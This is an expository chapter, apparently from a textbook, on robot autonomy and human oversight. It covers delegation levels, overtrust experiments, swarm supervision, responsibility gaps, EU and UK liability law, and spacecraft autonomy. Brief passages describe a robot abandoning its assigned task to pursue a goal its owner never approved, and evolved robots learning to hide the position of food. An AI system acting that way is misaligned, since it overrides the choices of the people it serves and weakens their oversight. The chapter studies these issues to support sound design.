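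Good evidence may take a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 2.9% of crossings, it would have to complete 104 in a row without a failure. A robot that really is 98% reliable would do that only about one time in eight.

### What the robot decides, proposes and refers

The range may be wide because the robot does well in some situations and badly in others. If it can tell them apart, it can act alone where it does well and ask for help where it does badly. This is called adjustable autonomy, because the robot's freedom to decide changes with the situation.

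In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish closed delegation, where the robot only carries out specified steps, from open delegation, where it is given a goal and works out the steps. Open delegation is often unavoidable because the person lacks up-to-date local knowledge. The task's success also needs checking, and the person can do this, give the job to the robot or a third party, or leave it undone. An owner who lets a robot choose its route and report on its own success has delegated the checking as well as the choice of route.

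Helpers may also differ in how far they depart from their instructions. At one extreme, a helper does exactly what somebody requested. At the other, it drops the requested result to serve an interest the person had overlooked, as a pipeline robot would if it abandoned its inspection to follow a suspected gas leak. The owner might be grateful, but the robot would have chosen its own goal, perhaps without the owner ever having agreed to that.

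Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, set out four levels of autonomy, which would apply to the pipeline robot roughly as follows:

| Level | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Takes control | Freeing the robot from a net |
| Verified | Approves each action beforehand | Passing under a cable |
| Supervised | Watches and can override | Working close to a valve |
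| Unsupervised | None | Choosing a speed over open seabed |

People first set which levels of autonomy the robot may use in each situation, with stricter limits where failure would be serious. The robot then learns from their approvals, refusals and overrides which permitted level works best overall, taking the person's time into account. It must ask permission before trying a level that people have not yet allowed.

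In a simulation, a delivery robot had to get through doors and across roads on a campus. At first it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. After 150 runs of the same delivery, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to a person. It needed only about 275 responses from people to reach that level of independence.

Basich and colleagues prove that such a robot will settle on the best level in each situation, but they assume that the person responds consistently and that the robot's abilities stay fixed. A robot that keeps reorganising its own behaviour breaks the second assumption, so it may use permissions that an earlier version of itself earned. Its owner could let permissions expire after a set number of hours or whenever the controller changes substantially. The robot also learns what people will allow, not what it can do safely, so if they approve too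 readily, it will learn to act alone too soon.

A robot also can't always stop and wait for an answer. In another simulation by Basich and colleagues, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could ask for approval before pulling out, but waiting was dangerous once it was in the lane, so a supervisor had to be ready to take over. The decision to enter such a situation therefore deserves more caution than the decisions made during it. When the operator is on another planet, the communication delay prevents them from taking over in time.

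In the mathematical model of *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a person can override the robot, but the robot regains control from the person only if both agree. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that an agent that gains autonomy must still respect the limits its user chose.

### When asking helps

An operator may be busy or wrong, so asking for help doesn't guarantee success, as the worked example assumed it would. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to predict whether it could make progress alone and whether a person's help would improve matters. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor site, and checked its object detections at the same time. Each completed three ten-minute sessions.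 The robot sent no alerts in one session, sent an alert whenever it had stopped or was no longer covering new ground in another, and used the learned policy in the third.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
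| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy got more done with fewer interruptions, but more than a third of its alerts still were not followed by help and then progress. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, so a robot can become a better partner without people trusting it more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule may have felt trustworthy because people could see why it sent an alert.

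### The evacuation experiment

People may also rely on a robot that has given them good reason not to. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It performed well for half of them and badly for the rest. Its mistakes included entering the wrong room and driving in circles, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

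While the participants read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the marked exit they had used to come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly.

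Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller trials of other failures. In one, the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit.

The main experiment does not prove that following the robot was foolish, because the robot pointed to an exit and, for all the participants knew, the fire was near the other one. The dark room is better evidence of a mistake, but only six people faced it. Thirteen people are also too few to rule out that up to about a fifth of the population would ignore a robot that had performed badly.

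It is also uncertain why participants followed the robot. Robinette and colleagues suggested that it had become an authority figure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered that participants may have sensed no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. In earlier virtual trials, people had not followed a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may increase reliance, partly because people shift responsibility onto the robot. But the virtual trials lacked both smoke and a physical robot, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of danger.

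### Later studies of reliance

Later work suggests that people may not follow robots in every emergency. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which most participants followed groups of people running towards a different exit instead of following the robot. The way a robot guides people also matters. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual experiment in which a robot that led people all the way to the exit persuaded more of them than robots that stood at corners and pointed. Wagner, who had worked on the 2016 experiment, warns that laboratory results may not hold in a real emergency, where people are frightened and confused.

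In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on a robot's advice in a task without smoke or physical danger. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, which participants did not know was random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

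When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after a disagreement. They still used some judgement, since accuracy would have fallen to about 46% if they had changed right and wrong answers equally often. Their choices did not depend on whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen, which is weak evidence against the idea that physical presence explains the evacuation result.

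People seem to resist bad advice better when they can check it against their own knowledge. Health workers in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than correct ones, even before they learned the right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, no participant reported blindly following a robot's moral advice, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. These self-reports are weaker evidence than Holbrook's, because people may not notice how much advice sways them. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people learned the true answer after each decision, and notes that people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Holbrook's participants never received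 such feedback, and an operator whose robot is inspecting an unfamiliar wreck may not either.

This can lower the value of asking. Suppose the robot at the cable is 90% reliable and proposes a path for the operator to approve. If the operator catches every bad proposal, asking is worth 2, as before. If the operator catches half of them, it is worth −3.25. If the operator approves everything, it is worth −8.5, 3 less than letting the robot decide alone. Asking operators to commit to an answer first is not enough to prevent this, because Holbrook's participants had done that. Operators probably need independent information, such as a view from a second camera.

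Designers can also trust a robot too little. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that people who do this check constantly and specify every step, which wastes the robot's local knowledge.

### Supervising a swarm

One operator can help only a limited number of robots. In the trials with Spot, the learned policy sent 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, and the robot took about 11 seconds to recover after each, or roughly two minutes in total. If each recovery needed the operator's full attention, five such robots would occupy one person completely. The estimate is rough because the operators in the trials also had another task, but it suggests why nobody can supervise a large swarm robot by robot.

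The operator has to monitor and command the group as a whole, and both are difficult. A summary number can fail to distinguish one crowd from two, as the entropy measure did. A command changes each robot's behaviour, but its effect on the group appears only after the robots have responded to one another. By then the operator may have concluded that the command failed and sent another.

An operator can do harm by intervening too early. Take the ten robots choosing between two identical shelters, with three resting in A, one in B and six still wandering. A's lead would probably grow if nobody interfered, even though the swarm looks undecided. A restart would erase that lead, and restarting every few minutes might keep the robots from ever gathering. If the operator moved two robots from A to B to even the numbers, B would have the lead instead, and most of the swarm would probably end up there.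 Researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence".

Waiting too long can also do harm, as it did when Richter's controller used loud noise on simulated hens that had already formed a tight cluster. To help operators judge how long to wait, designers can run simulations without intervention and measure how long the swarm usually takes to settle. An operator who knows that 95% of runs settle within 12 minutes has little reason to restart the swarm after five. Operators should wait only when the quality of the result is all that is at stake. If the robots are approaching a person or a safety limit, the stop command has to work at once, even if it disrupts the pattern.

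### What the population survey measured

In the German survey that Straube and colleagues discuss, respondents chose up to five areas where robots should have priority, from a list that included industry, farming, education and care. They also chose areas where robots should not work at all. Both answers showed that respondents preferred robots to work in space and the deep sea rather than in human care. Space and deep-sea exploration mostly ranked second and third among the priorities, and nobody wanted to keep robots out of either. Only 20% of respondents had a negative view of robots and AI.

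Besides distance, Straube and colleagues point to empathy, which people expect from a carer but do not associate with a machine. Neither reason concerns how often robots fail. Most respondents had probably never seen a deep-sea robot at work, and they were not reporting on tests of one.

Their preference can still be reasonable, because it may reflect how much harm a failure would do. If a failed attempt on an empty stretch of seabed loses only 20, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and delegating is better than asking. In a care home, where a failure could injure somebody, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time may not be good enough. So people can be right to accept the less reliable of two robots. But their acceptance isn't evidence that the robot is reliable, so an operator couldn't use it to justify sending the seabed robot to work beside an oil well.

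## Who is responsible when the robot causes harm

A robot may injure somebody even if its operator weighed the risks sensibly before leaving a decision to it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is then morally responsible. The European Union is replacing its laws on unsafe machines and on compensation for the people they injure. One imaginary case can test both the philosophical views and the law.

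A chemical company buys a six-legged robot to inspect the pipes in its plant. The robot's controller keeps learning after the sale to cope with wear and uneven floors. The manufacturer has run the robot for 2,000 hours without an accident, and the plant manager allows it on walkways shared with people. After four months, grit has stiffened one of its knees, and the robot develops a gait nobody has seen before, swinging a hind leg wide to keep its balance. A shift supervisor starts the robot on its usual morning round. A worker is crouching beside the walkway to read a gauge, and the leg breaks her wrist.

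### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause some harms for which no person is responsible. The argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns during use acts on rules that it has formed from its own experience. The manufacturer did not write these rules, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict them.
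3. For some of the harm such machines do, therefore, nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

In the plant, the engineers wrote a learning rule but no instruction to swing the leg. The manager had never seen the new gait, and the supervisor only pressed a start button. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he concluded that society would have to face a gap in both moral responsibility and legal liability that traditional ideas could not close.

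Robert Sparrow (2007) drew a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. If a weapon chooses its own targets, Sparrow argued, it is unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned that it could choose wrongly, or the officer who sent it, who could not control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense either, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such weapons. That requirement does not carry over directly to a chemical plant, where people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, but the same reasons for ruling out each candidate seem to apply to the broken wrist.

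### Tracing responsibility to the decision to delegate

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when the harm occurs, but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility. Porter looks at the earlier decision to delegate, which people usually make at two levels. High-level principals design the robot, limit it and approve it for a purpose, while low-level principals delegate to it on the spot. In the plant, the engineers are high-level principals and the supervisor is a low-level one. The manager, who approved the robot for shared walkways, belongs to both groups.

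Porter then distinguishes whether a harm is attributable to people from whether they are to blame for it. A harm is attributable to people if it gives others a basis for appraising them morally, and an unforeseen harm is attributable to both groups of principals because they took part in the delegation. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they considered only how likely and severe the harm was and left out other moral values, or if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed. Porter describes this standard as strict.

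At the plant, this means that the reason the robot keeps learning matters. If it has to keep adapting because it works among toxic leaks, where people would otherwise have to go, that purpose may justify some risk to bystanders. The justification is much weaker if it kept learning on the shared walkway only because the company did not want to pay for a second robot with a fixed gait. The manager could then be to blame, even though the manufacturer tested the robot carefully.

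Porter gives a similar example, in which a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt their pressure and speed to each person. A resident expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls so hard that it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody could have predicted that combination, but the home had chosen to let an adaptive machine pull on frail people's arms, and its manager may or may not be able to explain and defend that choice.

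Porter treats tracing responsibility through delegation as an exception to the usual conditions of knowledge and control, but it may be less of an exception than it seems. When the engineers released the robot, they knew that its gait could change, and they controlled whether it would keep learning. They therefore met both conditions for that decision, though not for the movement that broke the wrist.

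The supervisor is a harder case because he followed a schedule and may not have known that the robot learned. If the harm is attributable to him as well as to the engineers, a company might find it convenient to blame him. Porter can reply that attributing harm to somebody is not the same as blaming them. But the account then leaves the worker with nobody to blame if everybody was careful and the purpose was good, even though the people to whom the harm is attributed still owe her an explanation.

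### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what has to be in place before a machine starts work. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system, including the people and organisation around it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

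Neither condition requires anyone to steer the robot or approve each step. A person who can press a stop button still lacks meaningful control if events move too fast for them to understand. Porter describes a self-driving car that returns control to its passenger just before it hits a child, leaving her too little time to respond.

The plant robot fails the tracking condition. Its gait responded to the stiff knee and the floor, but if the controller received no information about people near its legs, it would have formed the same gait whether or not anyone was there. Adding a separate monitor that narrowed the leg swing whenever a person came close would let the system pass without changing the gait learner, because the robot as a whole would then respond to the relevant reason.

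Tracing fails in a less obvious way. One of the engineers may have known that a stiff joint could lead to wider steps, but never saw the walkway. The manager knew the walkway but believed the gait was fixed. The necessary understanding was split between them, so a proper handover would have helped more than a better algorithm.

Whether a self-organising robot can be under meaningful human control depends on how well someone must understand it. If someone had to be able to predict each gait, no such robot could ever qualify. It is more sensible to require an engineer to know how far a leg can reach and what will stop it, because those limits protect the worker. An engineer can know them without foreseeing any particular gait. The theory of meaningful human control is better for finding faults beforehand than for assigning blame afterwards. It can establish that a robot was not under meaningful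 control, but somebody must still ask who put it to work in that state.

### Denying the gap, or accepting it

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Blame for a deliberate choice is only one part of that practice. After the accident, the engineers can explain how the gait formed, the manufacturer can limit the leg swing on every robot it has sold, and the worker can demand both. Matthias could answer that all of this can happen even when nobody deserves blame, which was his point. To that extent, the two sides disagree about what to call "responsibility".

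A more damaging objection to Matthias concerns what people have to know to be responsible. A change of gait was foreseeable, because Der and Martius had published simulations of changing gaits in 2015, even though nobody could have predicted this particular gait. The manufacturer's record also justified little confidence. By the rule of thumb from the section on testing, 2,000 hours without an accident rule out only accident rates above about one in 670 hours. At eight hours a day, the robot had worked for about 960 hours when it injured the worker, so the record was compatible with an accident in that time, even before allowing for changes to the controller since the tests.

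The same goes for control. Nobody directed the leg, but the engineers could have limited its swing, and the manager could have kept the robot off the walkway while people were there. A gap in responsibility remains only if nobody could have foreseen that kind of hazard and everyone took reasonable precautions. That can happen with ordinary machines too, as when a brake fails because of a crack that no inspection could have found. Self-organisation probably makes such cases more common, because it lets a machine behave in more ways that people don't expect.

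John Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a responsibility gap may sometimes be welcome. In a tragic choice, something of moral importance is lost whatever a person does, and the person has to live with having chosen. Leaving such choices to machines could spare people that burden. The argument fits a rescue robot that can reach only one of two casualties, but not the plant, where nobody faced a dilemma and a narrower step would have harmed no one. Even the rescue service keeps some of the burden, because somebody has to give the robot a rule for choosing or, like Winfield's team, decide to leave it without one.

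### Could the robot itself be responsible?

Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a machine. In *Robots*, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü discuss a similar argument, that praise and blame have no meaning for a machine. They reply that engineers could program a machine so that blame matters to it in the way that goals and obstacles do, and could perhaps add artificial emotions. As a simple example, a robot with a drive could learn to avoid wide steps if a penalty after the accident raised its drive.

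Changing a robot's reward after it causes harm would be useful training, but it would not show the robot or the victim that the act was wrong, as punishment is also meant to do. The manufacturer could get the same result by editing a number or restoring last week's copy of the controller. If the company ran the same controller in 50 robots, it would also be unclear what counted as the offender.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü propose a more modest idea, functional responsibility. People would assign the robot responsibilities within a network of humans and machines, as a way of regulating that network. They state that this does not reduce the responsibilities of designers, manufacturers and users. They also criticise tying responsibility to blame, because people then treat an error as one agent's problem when the fault may lie in the system. In the plant, investigators taking this approach would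 ask why nobody checked the knees for grit and why the gauge was within reach of passing robots. This is a good way to prevent the next accident, but the robot still cannot answer to the worker for how it did its job.

Another argument is that a responsible agent has to understand what it is doing. Sifakis holds that trustworthy agency requires intentional action and the ability to understand the norms that apply to one's behaviour, and treats who can be held accountable as a separate, institutional question. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü object that people ascribe intentions to one another from behaviour alone, since nobody can look inside another person's mind, and that machines are easier to inspect. That is true, but inspecting this robot would give evidence that it does not understand what it is doing, because engineers could examine every connection in its gait controller and find nothing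 that distinguishes a worker from a post.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, because people competently judge which agents are moral agents without knowing whether non-humans are conscious. Gudmunsen does require intentional states, an adequate response to moral reasons, and autonomy. Artificial agents normally fail to qualify as moral agents because they do not combine the last two. If a machine responds to moral reasons only by deferring to people's moral judgement, it is not responsible for the result. A machine that somebody designed is generally not autonomous in the required sense.

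Self-organising robots illustrate this difficulty. A robot that follows a written constitution responds to moral reasons up to a point, but it takes them from whoever wrote the rules. The gait in the plant formed without anyone specifying it, but it doesn't respond to moral reasons. Gudmunsen considers evolution the most promising way to produce agents that respond to moral reasons and whose behaviour nobody specified. However, evolution produces whatever behaviour scores well, and the robots of Mitri and colleagues evolved to stop giving away the position of food.

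Porter also leaves open the possibility that future machines could bear some responsibility. They might learn to act out of genuine regard for others, which Porter thinks would be enough for a minimal share. Even then, the manager would still be responsible, because a human delegate and the person who appointed them can be responsible together.

### Why answerability does not pass with the task

If the manager had hired a human contractor to inspect the pipes, the contractor would have taken on some of the answerability, because a contractor can ask who uses the walkway, turn the job down, explain what went wrong and work differently afterwards. The manager would still be answerable for choosing that contractor and for the state of the site. A robot can inspect the pipes but can do none of these other things, so there is nobody to take on the contractor's share.

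Telling the worker that the robot chose the gait therefore does not answer her question. She wants to know why somebody let it choose, and only the people who made that decision can tell her. Giving the robot embodied values would not help. If it changed its gait to protect a strained knee joint, engineers could find the cause in the log, but the robot could not justify giving its knee priority over her wrist.

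Each person's responsibility depends on what they decided and what they knew. The engineers must explain why nothing limited the leg swing and whether they told the plant that the gait could change. The manager must explain why people and the robot shared a walkway. The supervisor has much to explain if he saw the robot swinging its leg and started the round anyway, but very little if the robot was standing still on its charger. If the manager had also let the robot choose its own goals, they would have to justify a much wider range of outcomes.

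Responsibility can also be unclear when so many people contribute a little to a harm that none seems responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is older than learning robots and has a more practical remedy. Before the robot starts work, the company can record who approved learning after deployment, who set the limits and who may stop the robot. A safety case is a natural place for this record.

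### European law at the end of 2026

The law can assign liability before philosophers agree on who is responsible, but in early December 2026 European law on robots is in transition between two sets of rules. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that machines must meet before sale. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for people injured by defective products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery.

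| Subject | Position in early December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of machinery | The 2006 Machinery Directive applies | The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Liability for defective products | The 1985 directive applies | The new directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have national laws in place by 9 December |
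| AI in machinery | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply | Equivalent requirements within machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but an official correction moved the date to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. Which liability rules apply depends more on the date of sale than on the date of the accident. If the manufacturer sold the plant robot in November 2026, the 1985 rules will still apply even if the robot develops its new gait and injures the worker in 2028.

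### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation refers to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", which describes the plant robot well. It treats such machines in two ways that are easy to confuse.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess six categories of product. Two of these cover only self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A detector that keeps learning to recognise people so that the robot can stop for them would qualify. The gait controller probably would not, because its function is to make the robot walk. If the emergency stop is an ordinary fixed circuit, the manufacturer may be able to sell the robot without any outside body examining how its gait could change.

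The general safety requirements apply either way. The European Union requires manufacturers to assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The engineers intended the gait to adapt, so they have to consider the hazards of adaptation. Whether the accident was a foreseeable hazard depends on how specifically one describes it. The engineers could easily foresee that some new gait might take up more room than those they tested, though nobody could have foreseen that a stiff knee would send one particular hind leg out to the side. Matthias's first step has the same ambiguity.

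Further requirements concern the control system of a self-evolving machine:

- It must not cause actions outside the machine's "defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer defined that space as the walkway, the leg left it when it struck a worker beside the walkway. If the definition was "the pump hall", it did not.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
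- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year.

Another rule, which covers all control systems, prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this rule prohibits the new gait altogether. But where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the regulation accepts a design that comes as close as possible. Standards bodies and courts will have to work out how close a self-organising robot has to come.

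The regulation's rules on changes after sale fit such robots less well. Whoever makes a change that the manufacturer did not foresee must have the machine reassessed if the change creates a new hazard and requires significant new protective measures. In the plant, no person changed the gait, so the rule could be read as giving nobody this duty. One could argue instead that the manufacturer had planned for adaptation, so the original assessment still has to cover it. That reading protects the worker better.

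### The AI Act's timetable for machinery

AI in machinery was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems, but the European Union's amendment of 8 July 2026 ended that overlap. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

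EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French occupational-risk body, says the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For the plant robot, it will also depend on whether its controller counts as high-risk. The amended definition of a "safety component" includes parts whose failure endangers people, which might cover a gait controller, but it doesn't name any part as included or excluded. Rules on monitoring after sale would be especially valuable for robots that keep learning, because tests before sale reveal little about them. A company that puts such a robot to work in 2027 will have to arrange that monitoring without such rules.

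### The injured worker's claim

Suppose now that the manufacturer sold the robot in 2027, so the new liability directive applies. The worker has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

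The European Union has also made it easier to prove a defect in a complicated product. If the worker's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. A manufacturer that had defined the movement space as the walkway might therefore lose on that point alone. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

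The manufacturer's most obvious defence is that the robot was safe when sold and became dangerous later. The directive removes this defence if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software it can still update. A court would have to decide whether connection strengths that the robot learned by itself count as software. Even if they do not, the worker can argue that the defect was there from the start, in a learning process that put no limit on the leg.

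The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is the legal counterpart of Matthias's gap, but it is narrower because it depends on what anyone could have known. The published simulations of changing gaits would therefore count against the manufacturer. Member states may withdraw the defence, within limits, so the outcome could differ between countries.

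The directive does not make the plant's owner liable merely for using a defective robot. The owner would count as a manufacturer, however, if its technicians had substantially modified the robot without the original manufacturer's involvement and then put it into service. Otherwise, any claim against the owner as employer depends on national law, including each country's arrangements for workplace accidents.

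The directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the owner of the valve that the pipeline robot broke would need another legal basis for a claim. The right also normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, so it would not usually cover harm from a dangerous gait that a robot first develops in its eleventh year.

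Evidence may disappear even sooner. The worker has three years to sue from when she knows of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires the safety data to be kept for only one year. That data is kept for the authorities and covers the safety systems, so it may not show how the gait developed. A company that wants to be able to explain an accident should keep copies of the learned controller for longer than the law requires.

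### The same accident in Great Britain

The new directive does not change the law in Great Britain, because the United Kingdom has left the European Union. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 European directive into British law, the worker could also claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. But a court would judge the robot by the safety people could expect when the manufacturer supplied it, and the manufacturer could argue that the defect did not exist then. The Act has no exception for software that the manufacturer can still update and no presumption to help claimants with complex technology. The worker's best argument would again be that the unlimited learning process was defective from the beginning, but she would have less legal help in proving it.

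She might have a stronger claim against her employer, but only if somebody was at fault. The Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 treats an employer as negligent if a defect in work equipment injures an employee and a third party was to blame for the defect, even if nobody can identify that party. This solves the problem of many hands, because she does not have to find out which engineer made the mistake.

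Northern Ireland follows the European Union's machinery rules under its special trading arrangement, the Windsor Framework. A Northern Ireland Assembly document links the 2026 amendment with those rules. So even within the United Kingdom, the safety requirements for the same robot can depend on whether it is used in a plant in Belfast or in Manchester.

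## Autonomous robots and robot teams in space

Commands from Earth take minutes to reach Mars, so an operator cannot immediately stop a robot there that swings its leg too wide, as a supervisor in a chemical plant could. Operators of distant spacecraft therefore have to leave some decisions to the machine. So far, they have mostly let planning software choose the actions and have chosen the goals themselves.

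### Signal delay and the cost of waiting

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay grows in proportion to the distance.

| Location | Distance from Earth | Delay one way | Delay there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| The probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999 | over 96.5 million km | over 5 minutes | almost 11 minutes |
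| Mars, on average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |

The distance to Deep Space 1 comes from NASA, and the distance to Mars comes from *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), an announcement by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The one-way signal delay to Mars varies between about 3 and 22 minutes as the planets move.

On 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 246 metres across Mars in two and a half hours. If a driver on Earth saw a boulder in one of its pictures and immediately ordered it to stop, the command would arrive 25 minutes after the rover took the picture. At its average speed that day, the rover would have moved about 41 metres by then. On the Moon, a rover at the same speed would have moved only seven centimetres before the command arrived. Soviet operators steered the Lunokhod rovers from Earth in the 1970s, so distance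 alone does not make autonomous driving necessary on the Moon.

A rover can lose much more time waiting for people than it loses to the signal delay. Engineers plan a Mars rover's activities a day at a time, and a rover that finishes early or meets an unexpected obstacle may have to wait for its next instructions. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that when people on Earth had to make the plans, Mars rovers were idle for up to 28% of the time. Since 2023, Perseverance has had an onboard planner that can rearrange its schedule, which could also cut its energy use by more than 10% in some campaigns.

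### Remote Agent and the deadlock that testing missed

In May 1999, NASA put an artificial intelligence program called Remote Agent in control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) explains that the operators could not know the exact conditions on board. They therefore told the program which goals to achieve in a given period and let it work out the commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnostic program looked for faults. If a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, for example, the planner could make a new schedule that left the camera running. Remote Agent planned from goals and operating rules that people had written, so it was not self-organising.

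Remote Agent took over just after 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. SpaceDaily (1999) reported that at 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace the problem to a deadlock, in which two processes running at the same time could not continue because each was waiting for an event that only the other could produce.

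The error depended on precise timing. A process would check whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, sleep until the next signal. If the signal came between the check and the sleep, the process missed it and slept anyway. The remedy is to prevent interruptions between those two steps.

Over 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the deadlock, and neither had about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. By the rule of thumb from the section on testing, 300 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure within the first 20 hours of flight would have been about 18%. More hours of the same tests might not have helped, because the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the error occurred. In 1997, a model checker, which tries unlikely orders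 of events as well as likely ones, had found an error with exactly the same structure in another part of the program.

The operators had kept a simple way to take back control. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. A separate program in the ordinary flight software handled all its messages to the spacecraft and could cut them off. Nayak and colleagues say this helped persuade the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

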